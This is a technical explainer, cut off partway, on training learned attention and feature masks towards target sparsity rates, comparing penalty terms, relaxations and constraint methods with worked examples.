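# Controlling the Sparsity of Learned Attention Masks: How Target Activation Rates Affect What the Maps Show

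## What a learned mask is and what its activation rate measures

A learned mask is a set of values between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes to control how much of an input, or of its own internal signals, a later part of the network receives. A value of 1 lets a position through unchanged, and 0 removes it. A binary mask holds only 0s and 1s, while a soft mask can also hold values in between. Researchers use masks to save computation on unimportant parts of an input, and to show people which parts a prediction depended on. A mask that keeps 90% of a photograph does little to show which parts mattered, and one that keeps 1% may leave out parts that affect the classification. Designers therefore often train a mask towards a chosen share of "on" positions, called the target rate.

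### A chooser and a predictor

The usual design has two networks. The chooser reads the whole input and outputs a mask. The predictor receives only the parts of the input that the mask keeps and produces the answer from them.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) applied the design to beer reviews that rate look, smell and other aspects separately. In its example, the reviewer gives the look five stars. The chooser should pick out "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the predictor should recover the rating from those words alone. Papers on text call the kept words a rationale. The training data contain only reviews and star ratings, with no labels for which words to pick. Instead, the chooser is trained to make a short selection that leads to nearly the same prediction as the full text.

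Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, built a version for images. Their chooser turns a picture into a soft mask of the same size, and a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, then labels the masked picture. Where the mask is 0, random noise with the picture's average brightness and spread replaces the pixels, because a black patch would look unlike anything in the training images. Where the mask is 0.5, the classifier receives an even blend of pixel and noise. The classifier also learns from unmasked pictures, so a user can compare its labels with and without the mask. In one test, the team pasted a jay onto a beach. An ordinary ResNet-18 labelled it a sea lion, and the masked model labelled it a jay. Their classifier also labelled it a jay without the mask, so applying the mask at test time cannot fully explain the improvement.

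### Pixels, words, feature maps and attention links

Some masks act inside the network rather than on pixels or words that a reader can look at directly. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) puts binary masks on feature maps, the grids of numbers that an image network computes at successive layers. In one of the paper's networks, these grids shrink from 56 by 56 positions to 7 by 7. For an image 224 pixels wide, each position on the coarsest grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so switching on one position highlights that whole square when someone overlays the mask on the image.

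Masks can also cover attention links. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention to move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a mask over attention holds one value for each pair of tokens. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) masks the links between two sentences in a model that judges whether one follows from the other. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts sampled 0-or-1 gates on the links inside pretrained language models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research that reverse-engineers neural networks, lists such training among the methods that build interpretability into a model. A map of attention links shows where information moves between positions,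 which is different from showing which words mattered.

All these masks change from one input to the next. Feature selection in the older sense produces one mask for a whole dataset. *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask* (Jia and Rinard, 2023) does this for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and produces a fixed list of pixel locations that applies to every digit. An engineer can use such a list to decide which measurements to take, but not to explain why the network read a particular digit as a 7. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) named the per-example version instancewise feature selection.

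The more familiar heatmaps are computed after training. GradCAM derives a map from the gradients of a finished classifier, and the occlusion method slides a patch across the picture and records how far the model's confidence falls. Neither changes how the model reaches its answer, whereas a mask inside the model determines what the predictor receives. Each heatmap also explains the score for one particular class, such as "jay", while the mask of Formby and colleagues is computed before the classifier predicts a class. They suggest this is why their masks often cover regions that the heatmaps don't highlight. The method of Chen and colleagues falls between the two. They train a chooser to explain an existing model, using a second network that approximates the model's outputs from the selected features. Their mask is learned, but the model being explained never has to work from the masked input.

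### What the activation rate counts

For a binary mask, the activation rate is the number of 1s divided by the number of positions. For a soft mask, it is usually the mean value, so two very different masks can have the same rate. A mask with 30 positions at 1 and 70 at 0 has a mean of 0.3, and so does a mask with all 100 positions at 0.3, but the first selects 30 positions while the second dims every position equally. Formby and colleagues warn that this kind of uniform dimming can satisfy a simple penalty on mask size. Bastings and colleagues, whose masks can hold intermediate values, count a word as selected whenever its value is not zero, which would give the evenly dimmed mask a rate of 100%. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

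It also matters whether the rate holds in every example or only on average. Chen and colleagues let the user set a number k, and their explainer keeps the k highest-scoring features of each input. *Dynamic Convolutions* (Verelst and Tuytelaars, 2019), which uses masks to let an image network skip computation at unimportant positions, sets an average budget instead. A budget of 0.7 means that the masked layers should carry out 70% of their operations on average. The budget counts arithmetic operations, so it only roughly matches the share of active positions. The average is taken over a batch of images and all the masked layers, so a plain image may use far fewer operations than a cluttered one.

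A fixed count is easy to state, but it highlights k words even in a review whose verdict rests on one. An average lets the size of the selection vary with the input, and it permits rates that no fixed count can reach. In the GPT-2 language model that Draye and colleagues trained, only 0.22% of attention links stayed active. With sequences of 64 tokens, that is at most about one link per attention head for every seven tokens. Keeping the single strongest link for each token would leave at least seven times as many. However, an average is a poor guide to any one map, since a mean of 25% is compatible with 5% in one picture and 45% in the next.

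### Why a mask tends to stay fully on

A classification loss penalises only wrong answers. Keeping a position adds no penalty, while dropping it may remove evidence, so the loss gives no incentive to switch anything off. Verelst and Tuytelaars state that without further constraints the best setting is to process every position. Bastings and colleagues make the same point for text, where the chooser can keep the whole input, making the system an ordinary text classifier. In *Content-Adaptive Downsampling in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), the mask instead marks regions to process at lower resolution, so training can end with an all-zero mask and full resolution everywhere.

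Formby and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With the full objective, accuracy on masked images was 67.2%. When they removed the part of the objective that controls sparsity, accuracy rose to 74.9%, but the masks turned almost uniformly white and so did not show which parts of a picture mattered.

The tendency is strong but not universal. On a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Alshami and colleagues found that masks placed between the successive layers of a network stayed 100% active without a sparsity term. In their own design, the network first processes the whole image, then applies masks along a second pathway that runs from the deepest layer back towards the earlier ones. Those masks fell to about 71% active, also without a sparsity term. The team hypothesizes that the direction of processing causes the difference.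 Masks that are 71% active still cover most of the image, and the team also added a term for the target rate when they wanted tighter masks.

### Training through yes-or-no choices

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. This does not work for a yes-or-no choice. If a position switches on at a score of 0.5, moving its score from 0.20 to 0.21 changes nothing downstream, so the gradient is zero. Making the choice at random does not help, because the ordinary gradient calculation cannot pass through a random draw. Lei and colleagues instead sampled several rationales for each text and shifted probability towards those with lower loss. This gives gradient estimates that are correct on average but noisy.

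Most of the image masks above rely on a relaxation, a continuous stand-in for the choice. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed the common one, and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) arrived at it independently. For an on-or-off mask, Verelst and Tuytelaars simplify it to a short calculation at each position:

1. The chooser outputs a score m. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and σ(m) is the probability that the position is on. A score of 1 gives 73%.
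2. The program draws two random numbers, g₁ and g₂, from a fixed distribution named after the statistician Gumbel, and adds their difference to the score. The total is positive with probability exactly σ(m), so its sign makes the on-or-off draw.
3. A second sigmoid turns the total into a smooth value, y = σ((m + g₁ − g₂)/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. If the total is 0.6, then y is 0.65 at a temperature of 1 and 0.998 at a temperature of 0.1.
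4. When the network computes its prediction, it rounds y to 0 or 1. When it computes gradients, it uses the slope of the unrounded y.

The trick works because the randomness is now an added number that does not depend on the network's parameters, so the loss varies smoothly with the score. As Jang and colleagues explain, a low temperature makes y nearly binary but the gradients erratic, while a high temperature steadies the gradients but leaves y further from binary. The gradients are also computed for the smooth problem, so they are biased for the original yes-or-no problem.

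At test time, Verelst and Tuytelaars remove the noise and turn a position on if its score is above zero. A position with a 40% chance of being on during training is therefore always off at test time. They also remove the noise for the last fifth of training so that the network can adapt. Because the activation rate on test data (the realised rate) can differ from the rate seen in training, it is better to measure it than to assume the two are equal.

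Bastings and colleagues use a different relaxation. They draw a value from a smooth distribution, stretch its range from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1, and then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The result is often exactly 0 or 1 and otherwise falls between them.

### The measures that later comparisons rely on

A selection is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from the kept part alone as from the whole input. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) gives a strict definition, in which every possible answer must have the same probability given the kept features as given all the features. Its subtitle refers to cheating by encoding the answer in the choice of features.

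Precision, recall and overlap measure how well a mask agrees with human annotations. Suppose annotators marked 20 words in a 100-word review, and a mask keeps 10 words, 9 of which they marked. Precision, the share of kept words that were annotated, is 90%. Recall, the share of annotated words that the mask keeps, is 45%. Intersection over union divides the 9 shared words by the 21 words chosen by the mask, the annotators or both, which gives 0.43. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationales, counts a predicted span as a match only if its intersection over union is above 0.5. For soft masks, it instead varies a threshold on the scores and computes the area under the precision-recall curve.

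The activation rate limits the precision and recall a mask can achieve. In this example, a mask with a 10% activation rate cannot have recall above 50%, however well it is chosen, and a mask that is fully on has perfect recall but 20% precision. For this reason, Lei and colleagues compared the precision of different methods at nearly equal selection rates. For a beer's appearance, the methods selected 13% or 14% of the words.

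The energy pointing game (EPG) score, a counterpart for images, divides the attribution inside the annotated object by the total attribution in the map. A completely even map scores the share of the image that the object fills, so if a bird fills a fifth of the image, a score of 0.2 is no better than an even map's. Alshami and colleagues compute the score mainly from GradCAM heatmaps of the trained model, so their EPG results describe the masks only indirectly.

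Insertion and deletion curves test a map against the model's behaviour. In the deletion test of *RISE* (2018), a program removes pixels in the map's order of importance and records the model's confidence in the class. A fast drop in confidence, and so a small area under the curve, indicates a better map. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both tests need a ranking of the pixels, but a binary mask only sorts them into two groups. The almost white CIFAR-100 masks barely rank the pixels and, as one would expect, scored 27% on insertion, against 61% for the full method of Formby and colleagues.

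According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that pick out important regions sharply score better on the deletion curve, while more spread-out maps score better on the insertion curve, which starts from a blank image. A change in the target rate could therefore improve one score and worsen the other.

None of these measures captures interpretability on its own. A fully white mask is perfectly sufficient, and a single pixel on the bird has perfect precision. Agreement with annotators cannot establish what the model relied on because, as *RISE* argues, people have no access to the true cause of its decision. *REFER* (2023), a method for extracting rationales, reports separate scores for faithfulness to the model, plausibility to human readers, and accuracy on the task. It also averages them into a single score, which can rise while one of the three falls.

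## Training objectives that set a target rate

Designers keep masks from staying fully on by adding a mask-dependent term to the training objective. These terms differ in how they set the target rate and in how they treat a mask that spreads small values everywhere instead of selecting anything.

A mask with ten positions and a target rate of 10% illustrates the second difference. A decisive mask with one 1 and nine 0s has a mean of 0.1, and so does a uniform mask with 0.1 everywhere. In the formulas below, m₁ to mₙ are the mask values, r is their mean, t is the target rate, L is the loss on the task, and λ is a weight the designer chooses.

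In a soft mask, a value of 0.1 scales a position to a tenth of its strength, whereas in a mask sampled as 0s and 1s, it is the probability that the position is on. If ten positions are sampled independently with a probability of 0.1 each, one is on average active, but which positions are active varies between draws, and in 35% of draws none are.

### Penalties on the size of the mask

The simplest approach charges for the total of the mask:

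L + λ · (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

The sum of the mask's values is its L1 norm. An L0 penalty instead counts the nonzero values. Lei and colleagues used an L0 penalty for their rationales. They also penalised every switch between kept and dropped words, which favours whole phrases.

With ten positions, a decisive mask that sets one position to 1 and the rest to 0 has an L1 norm of 1, and so does a uniform mask that sets every position to 0.1. The uniform mask cuts the penalty by 90% compared with a fully active mask, and it may do so without hurting the predictor. If the mask simply multiplies the input, the predictor's next layer can multiply by ten and recover every position. Formby and colleagues cite this dimming problem as their reason for avoiding L1. Their own masks blend in noise, so a pixel at 0.1 is 90% noise and no later layer can restore it by rescaling. This limits dimming but doesn't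 prevent it, because a picture at half strength is often still recognisable.

The L0 count is 1 for the decisive mask and 10 for the uniform one, and lowering mask values without setting them to zero does not reduce it. However, the count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. To handle this, Jia and Rinard keep a real-valued score for each position and round it to 0 or 1. During training, they compute the gradient as if the rounding step were not there. Because every mask value is 0 or 1, the L0 and L1 norms are equal.

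Neither penalty includes a target rate. With a binary mask, switching a position off lowers the total loss if the task loss rises by less than the weight λ. How many positions meet that condition depends on the data, so a designer who wants a particular rate has to search for the λ that produces it. For their feature selection, Jia and Rinard start the search at 0.001. On a dataset of spoken letters with 617 features, the weights they found ranged from 0.016 for the smallest feature set to 0.001 for the largest. They also smooth the mask over training steps, because it can change after every step and the count when training stops would otherwise be partly accidental.

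Searching for a penalty weight that gives the target rate can be tedious, and it may also fail. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier with gates that switch off parts of the network. These gates make the network smaller rather than explain its predictions, but the mathematics is the same as for attention masks. More than 80% of the gates stayed on as the team raised the penalty weight over several orders of magnitude, then the share dropped suddenly to below 40%. The team notes that in problems of this kind, some rates may be unreachable at any penalty weight.

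A penalty on the activation rate can leave some rates out of reach, whatever its weight. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best mask at a rate of 10% has a task loss of 1.0, the best at 30% has a loss of 0.8, and the best at 50% has a loss of 0.2. With a penalty of λ times the rate, the 50% mask has the lowest total loss for every λ below 2, and the 10% mask has the lowest for every λ above 2. No value of λ selects the 30% mask, but requiring a rate of at most 30% does.

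Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, also object that weighted penalties make masks hard to interpret. They explain a trained image classifier by optimising a separate mask for each image, instead of training a model to produce masks. Earlier work on such masks subtracted weighted penalties for size and roughness from the classifier's score. Because score, area and roughness have no common unit, the differences between masks made with different weights have no clear meaning.

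### A penalty that stops at a threshold

The smallest change that introduces a target is to stop charging once the mask is small enough:

L + λ · max(0, r − t)

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, use a penalty on selection rates above a threshold as a baseline for models that select sentences from a text. The penalty is zero below the threshold and rises with constant slope λ above it, which pushes the rate down towards the threshold.

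Both ten-position masks have a rate of 0.1, so their penalty is 0. A mask that selects nothing also has a penalty of 0, so t is strictly a ceiling rather than a target. The rate should in principle still end up at the ceiling, because the task loss usually falls as the predictor receives more input, but trained masks can settle well below it. The rate can also stay above the ceiling if λ is too small, because keeping extra positions lowers the total loss when each extra unit of rate reduces the task loss by more than λ.

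Paranjape and colleagues also tried to learn the threshold t along with the mask instead of choosing it. The penalty then failed to keep the masks sparse. Training raised t to nearly 1, which removes the penalty for any mask, and the models ended up selecting 99% of the sentences on film reviews and 98% on a fact-checking task.

### Squared error, with a target that falls during training

Alshami and colleagues penalise deviations in both directions:

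L + λ · (r − t)²

Their network has binary masks at several stages, so the full objective sums both this term and a classification loss over the stages. Each stage can have its own target. They set λ to 6 in every experiment, which brings the penalty to the same order of magnitude as the classification loss.

Both ten-position masks again have a penalty of 0, because the term depends only on the mean of the mask values. Sampling adds a small penalty on intermediate probabilities. If each of ten positions is active with probability 0.1, the number of active positions varies between draws, and the squared error averages 0.009. This average shrinks as masks grow, and for a grid of 56 by 56 positions it is about 0.00003.

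A squared penalty also leaves the rate above the target, because the penalty's slope approaches zero near the target while the task loss still falls as the mask grows. The rate settles where 2λ(r − t) equals the amount by which the task loss falls per unit of extra rate. With λ at 6 and a task loss that falls by 0.6 per unit, the rate settles 5 percentage points above the target. A larger λ narrows the gap but makes the penalty dominate early training, when the mask is far from its target.

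Alshami and colleagues avoid that early shock by starting training with t at 100%, so the whole network can operate unconstrained. They then lower t every epoch (one pass through the training data) until it reaches its final value, and hold it there. In one schedule they illustrate, t starts to fall at epoch 10 of 200 and takes 100 epochs to reach 30%, an average of 0.7 percentage points per epoch. A fully active mask that faced the 30% target at once would incur a penalty of 6 × 0.7², or 2.94, at every stage. If the mask lags only one step behind the falling target, the penalty is about 0.0003.

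The team reports that this annealing makes training more stable and improves the masks. However, its "no annealing" comparison runs omit the whole rate penalty, so they do not separate the benefit of the gradual schedule from the benefit of having a target. Other methods also start from a fully active mask. Fong and colleagues set every mask value to 1 at first and double λ twice during optimisation, while Jia and Rinard freeze the mask for the first tenth of training.

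### Divergence from a Bernoulli prior

A different family of objectives treats the target as a probability distribution and penalises the distance from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a single on-or-off choice with probability p and a target of t, it is

KL(p, t) = p · ln(p/t) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))

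The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Formby and colleagues trace the use of this penalty for sparsity to sparse autoencoders. These networks reconstruct their input from hidden units, most of which should be off for any one example. The penalty compares each unit's average activation with a low target rate. Because the penalty uses an average, a unit can be fully on for some examples and fully off for the rest. If a designer applied the same formula to the mean of a mask, both ten-position masks would have a divergence of 0, as with the squared error.

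Paranjape and colleagues instead apply the formula to every position of every example and add up the results:

L + β · [KL(p₁, t) + KL(p₂, t) + … + KL(pₙ, t)]

Here pⱼ is the probability that the chooser keeps sentence j, and β is a weight. For the decisive mask, the position at 1 contributes ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, and each of the nine positions at 0 contributes ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. The total is about 3.25 nats, compared with exactly 0 for the uniform mask. Taken alone, this objective therefore favours the uniform mask, which gives every sentence the same probability.

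The reason lies in its derivation from the information bottleneck, which seeks a compressed version Z of an input X that keeps as little information about X and as much about the answer Y as possible. Computing the information between X and Z exactly is impractical, but the average divergence of Z from any fixed distribution gives an upper limit on it. The team takes Z to be the masked text and uses a fixed distribution that keeps each sentence with probability t. The divergence then splits into the Bernoulli formula above and a remainder. If a sentence's chance of selection is unrelated to how probable the text is, the remainder averages t times the entropy (total uncertainty) of the input. The team drops this term because it is constant for a fixed t.

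Averaged over a dataset, the penalty equals the information that the on-off choices carry about the input, plus the divergence of each position's average rate from the target. If every mask is decisive and the active position varies so that each of the ten is on in 10% of the examples, the average rates match the target, and the whole 3.25 nats is information about the input. The objective therefore penalizes information that an explanation has to carry, since an explanation should differ from one input to the next.

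The task loss must therefore push the chooser towards decisive choices, and how far it succeeds depends on β. Suppose, as an idealised case, that one sentence of ten settles a yes-or-no question and that without it the predictor guesses at even odds, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With β at 1, the objective is lowest when the chooser keeps the crucial sentence with a probability of only 18% and each of the others with a probability of 10%. With β at 0.1, the probability for the crucial sentence rises to 99%, but the average rate rises to 19%, nearly twice the 10% target.

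Paranjape and colleagues set β to 1 after finding that the results were not very sensitive to it. This can work partly because their method ranks sentences by probability at test time and selects the top share t, so a sentence with a probability of 18% is selected as long as the others are lower. They use the target as the prior during training and as a fixed budget at test time. They set it to the share of text that human annotators marked, where that is known, and otherwise tune it.

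When the model learns t, the remainder in the derivation is no longer constant, so the team adds it back to the objective, where it penalizes a high t. With this term, models that learned t selected 45% of sentences on film reviews and 14% on fact-checking, fairly close to the 40% and 20% that the team had chosen by tuning. However, the designer has to set the term's weight instead of t.

### Divergence from a Beta prior

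Formby and colleagues wanted a penalty that favours mask values near 0 and 1, so they compare the full distribution of mask values with a target Beta distribution. A Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters. When both are below 1, the probability concentrates near 0 and 1. They set the parameters to 0.2 and 0.5 in all their experiments.

These settings imply a target rate of about 29%, the mean of the Beta distribution, which is the first parameter divided by the sum of both (0.2/0.7). Around 51% of the target distribution lies below 0.1, 10% lies above 0.9, and 39% lies in between, so the target allows many intermediate values. The team wants some of these as soft edges around the objects.

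The penalty takes three steps for each picture:

1. Compute the mean r and the variance v of the mask's pixel values.
2. Find the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance. Its parameters are r · s and (1 − r) · s, where s = r(1 − r)/v − 1.
3. Compute the KL divergence of this fitted distribution from the target. The penalty is the average over the pictures in a batch.

This penalty can detect dimming because it uses the variance, and a uniformly dimmed mask has almost none. The ten-position example needs a target with a mean of 0.1, such as a Beta distribution with parameters 0.07 and 0.63, which keeps the parameter sum of 0.7. A nearly uniform mask, with five positions at 0.09 and five at 0.11, has a divergence of about 3.7 nats, and the divergence grows without limit as the values get closer together.

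The fit fails for a mask made up only of 0s and 1s. Its variance is r(1 − r), the highest possible for its mean, so s and both fitted parameters are 0, and no Beta distribution has those parameters. The fit also fails for a mask whose values are all equal, because step 2 divides by the variance, which is 0. An implementation needs some safeguard, such as a limit on the fitted parameters.

The penalty becomes large even before the mask is fully binary. With one position at 0.991 and nine at 0.001, the divergence is about 30 nats, eight times that of the nearly uniform mask. The penalty is lowest, at 0, for a mask with one position at 0.79 and nine at about 0.02. The objective therefore rewards contrast up to a point and heavily penalises anything sharper. That suits the team's wish for soft edges, but a designer who wants strictly binary masks would do better with another objective.

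A penalty on the spread of mask values does not depend on where those values occur in the image. In abdominal ultrasound scans, Formby and colleagues found that the black background largely satisfied the penalty, so the masks could keep much of the scan itself. They conclude that the target may need adjusting for each task.

### Lagrange multipliers

With a fixed λ, the designer sets the price of a position and the rate follows. Lagrange multipliers reverse the roles: the designer sets the rate, and training adjusts the price until the mask meets it. Bastings and colleagues write the objective as

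L + λ · (R − t)

where R is the expected activation rate. The network's parameters move to lower this expression, while λ moves to raise it. In the basic version, each training step adds a small multiple of R − t to λ. As long as the mask is too large, λ grows and the pressure on the mask increases. When the mask is too small, λ falls.

The added term is zero at the target, but its slope there is still λ, whereas the slope of the squared error is zero. The multiplier can therefore settle at the value that exactly offsets the slope of the task loss, which keeps the activation rate at the target instead of slightly above it.

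The method works best if the program can compute R exactly instead of estimating it from random draws. Bastings and colleagues designed their mask distribution, HardKuma, with this in mind. It builds on the Kumaraswamy distribution, which has two shape parameters, a and b, and a simple formula for the probability that a value falls below k:

F(k) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ

The chooser outputs a and b for every word. To draw a mask value, the program turns a random number u between 0 and 1 into a Kumaraswamy value:

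k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

It then stretches this value, for example to −0.1 + 1.2k, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

A mask value is exactly 0 when k is below 0.1/1.2, so the probability of a zero is F(0.083). With a and b both at 0.5, this probability is 15.7%. The probability of an exact 1 is 20.6%, and the remaining 63.7% of draws fall between 0 and 1. The expected number of active words, or expected L0, has a closed form: the sum over all words of one minus the probability of a zero. It varies smoothly with a and b, so it can be trained with gradients, whereas the plain L0 count has no gradient to train with.

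Lowering the mask values does not reduce this count. If all ten positions are fixed at 0.1, they are all still non-zero, and the excess over the target is 0.9. But the constraint cannot distinguish the decisive mask from one in which each position has a 10% probability of being non-zero, because R is 10% for both.

The expected count is just as easy to compute for ordinary on-or-off masks, where it is the sum of the probabilities. But when Bastings and colleagues used the multiplier with such a model, trained with the noisy sampling method of Lei and colleagues, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word. Training therefore needs steady gradients of the task loss as well as an exact formula for the rate. HardKuma provides these gradients by making each mask value a smooth function of u almost everywhere.

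Multipliers can also push the rate past the target, because they accumulate past errors. Suppose the rate exceeds the target by 0.5 for 100 steps, and each step adds 1% of the excess to λ, which reaches 0.5. If the rate then falls to 0.05 below the target, λ needs 1,000 steps to return to zero, and it pushes the rate down throughout. Gallego-Posada and colleagues, who require only that the rate stay at or below the target, reset λ to zero as soon as the network meets the requirement, which they call a dual restart. This removes the penalty, so the rest of training can improve accuracy.

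Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, object that a reset depends on knowing exactly when the constraint holds. A noisy estimate can trigger it too early, and it does not suit a target that the rate should equal. They borrow a rule from control engineering. At each step, λ changes by

κ₁ · e + κ₂ · (change in the running average of e)

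where e is the current excess over the target, and κ₁ and κ₂ are step sizes. The first part is the ordinary update. The second part is negative while the excess shrinks, so λ can begin to fall before the rate reaches the target. In a test on sparse networks, this rule removed the overshoot that the ordinary update had produced.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConSA*, combine the multiplier with a squared error:

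L + λ · (R − t) + φ · (R − t)²

The masks determine which attention heads of a language model can attend to the whole preceding text and which are limited to a window of recent tokens. The target is the share of heads limited to the window, so a target of 70% corresponds to a 30% activation rate for full attention. In the training objective, the linear term, weighted by λ, moves the balance point to the target, and the squared term, weighted by φ, damps large deviations. Training updates both weights by gradient ascent. The gradient for φ is the squared deviation from the target, which is never negative, so φ never decreases.

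Chen, Yang and colleagues use gates based on a stretched and clipped version of the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which gives a closed-form probability that a gate is non-zero. They treat this probability as the gate's mean, although the two are equal only when every gate has settled at 0 or 1. They rely on the gates to settle during training and then round them. They also distinguish between a target for the whole model and a target for each layer. With 28 layers of eight key-value heads and a target of one half, the global version moves 112 heads to a window, distributed across the layers in any way, while the layer version moves exactly four in each layer.

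### Sorting the mask, or keeping the top k

Fong and colleagues build the requirement for a binary mask into the penalty itself. They sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare the result with a template. For a target rate t, the template has a share 1 − t of zeros followed by a share t of ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, multiplied by λ. They chose this method over counting the values close to 1, which needs an extra setting to define "close".

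For ten positions and a target of 10%, the template is nine 0s and then a 1. The sorted decisive mask matches it, so the penalty is 0. The uniform mask differs from the template by 0.1 at nine places and by 0.9 at one, so its penalty, the sum of the squared differences, is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90. Only a binary mask with the right number of 1s has a penalty of zero.

The penalty's gradient pulls the highest values, as many as the target permits, towards 1 and all the others towards 0. If the two highest values in the example are 0.30 and 0.29, the first moves up and the second moves down. The penalty is the same wherever the single 1 falls, so the classifier's score has to determine its position. A strong penalty could lock in an arbitrary choice before the score has separated the candidates. Fong and colleagues start λ at 300 and double it after one third and again after two thirds of the 1,600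 optimisation steps. They argue that a large λ works as a hard constraint, so its exact value has little influence on the final mask. The mask must also be smooth, which they ensure by how they construct it rather than with another penalty.

Top-k selection keeps only the k highest-scoring positions, so it needs no rate penalty. With ten positions and k set to 1, the mask always selects exactly one position and is never uniform. But if all the scores are equal, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule picks that position, and a reader cannot tell the resulting mask from one that reflects a clear preference.

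Ranking causes the same problem with gradients as rounding. In their 2018 method for explaining existing models, Chen, Song and colleagues replaced ranking during training with k soft random draws, each of which puts most of its weight on one position. The mask value at each position is the highest value that any draw gives it. Two draws can land on the same position, so the training mask may cover fewer than k positions. With ten equal scores and k = 2, this happens about one time in ten.

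Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, adapted this sampling to rationales of a chosen length and added the sorted-mask penalty to make the length more precise. Their version of the penalty uses the unsquared distance between the sorted mask and the template, which gives 0.95 for the uniform mask. They chose joint sampling because independent choices can separate words that belong together, for example by keeping "life-affirming" but dropping the "not" before it. They trained a separate model for each of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text.

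### Which objectives favour a decisive mask

The table gives the value of each term, without its weight, for the two ten-position masks.

| Term | Decisive mask | Uniform mask | What the term controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 1 | 1 | Total only, no target |
| L0 count | 1 | 10 | Number of non-zero values, no target |
| Threshold penalty | 0 | 0 | Upper limit on the mean |
| Squared rate error | 0 | 0 | Mean |
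| Bernoulli KL, summed over positions | 3.25 | 0 | Rate, with a cost for decisiveness |
| Beta KL, fitted by moments | undefined | undefined | Mean and spread, with soft edges |
| Excess in expected L0, 0.1 as a probability | 0 | 0 | Mean probability of being non-zero |
| Excess in expected L0, 0.1 as a fixed value | 0 | 0.9 | Share of non-zero values |
| Sorted-mask loss | 0 | 0.90 | Exact count and binary values |
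| Top-k selection | only possible result | cannot occur | Exact count and binary values |

The threshold penalty and the squared error fix or limit only the mean of the mask values. A multiplier on the expected L0 constrains only the mean of the probabilities, although it does prevent dimming. The sorted-mask loss and top-k selection favour decisive masks by design, and the Beta prior favours high contrast but not binary values. The Bernoulli prior sets the rate but discourages decisive masks.

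An objective that fixes only the mean can still be adequate if the mask is binary. If each position has a 0.1 probability of being kept, a crucial position is missing from 90% of the samples, and the predictor often fails. The task loss then pushes the chooser towards a definite selection, so the squared error is a reasonable choice for the binary masks of Alshami and colleagues. With a soft mask that multiplies the input, the predictor may be able to undo uniform dimming, in which case the task loss does not push the chooser in this way. Soft masks therefore need a term that depends on the individual values as well as their mean.

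### Fixing the loss and minimising the rate

All the targets above fix the size of the mask and leave the accuracy to follow. A designer can also do the opposite and look for the smallest mask that keeps the loss at or below a ceiling c. With a multiplier μ, the objective becomes

R + μ · (L − c)

The multiplier μ grows while the loss is above the ceiling, which makes the mask expand, and shrinks once the loss is low enough. Dividing the expression by μ gives the task loss plus a weighted size penalty, as before, but here the designer specifies the loss ceiling. Draye and colleagues train their attention gates this way, holding the loss close to its original value.

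Fong and colleagues apply the idea to single pictures without a second multiplier. They compute the best mask at six areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, and choose the smallest mask whose score for the class reaches a required level. In most of their examples, that level is the score of the unaltered picture. For a photograph of a porcupine, a mask covering about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole picture. If the search finds the best mask at every area, then no mask at a smaller tested area could have reached the required level.

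Whether to fix the activation rate or the loss depends on what should stay comparable across pictures. Suppose a model needs one of ten positions to classify one picture and three to classify another. A fixed target rate of 10% cuts two necessary positions from the second mask. A fixed loss ceiling for each picture gives rates of 10% and 30%, so the size of each mask shows how much evidence the model needed. If the ceiling applies only to the average loss over a dataset, training can offset a high loss on one picture with a low loss on another, which makes the size of an individual mask harder to interpret.

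Fixing the loss does not by itself solve the dimming problem. If R is the mean of a soft mask, training can lower R by dimming every position, as long as the predictor can compensate. Fong and colleagues avoid this because the sorted-mask loss shapes every mask they compare, and Draye and colleagues avoid it because their gates are binary.

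## How closely trained masks meet their targets

During training, the loss term for the target activation rate competes with the task loss, so the finished mask can miss its target. Designers also usually train with probabilities or random draws but then display a single fixed mask, so a mask can meet the target by one measure and miss it by another.

### Expected, sampled and cutoff rates

The expected rate is the mean probability that the chooser assigns to the positions. The sampled rate is the share of positions that are on after a random draw. The cutoff rate is the share of positions whose probability exceeds a fixed value, usually 0.5.

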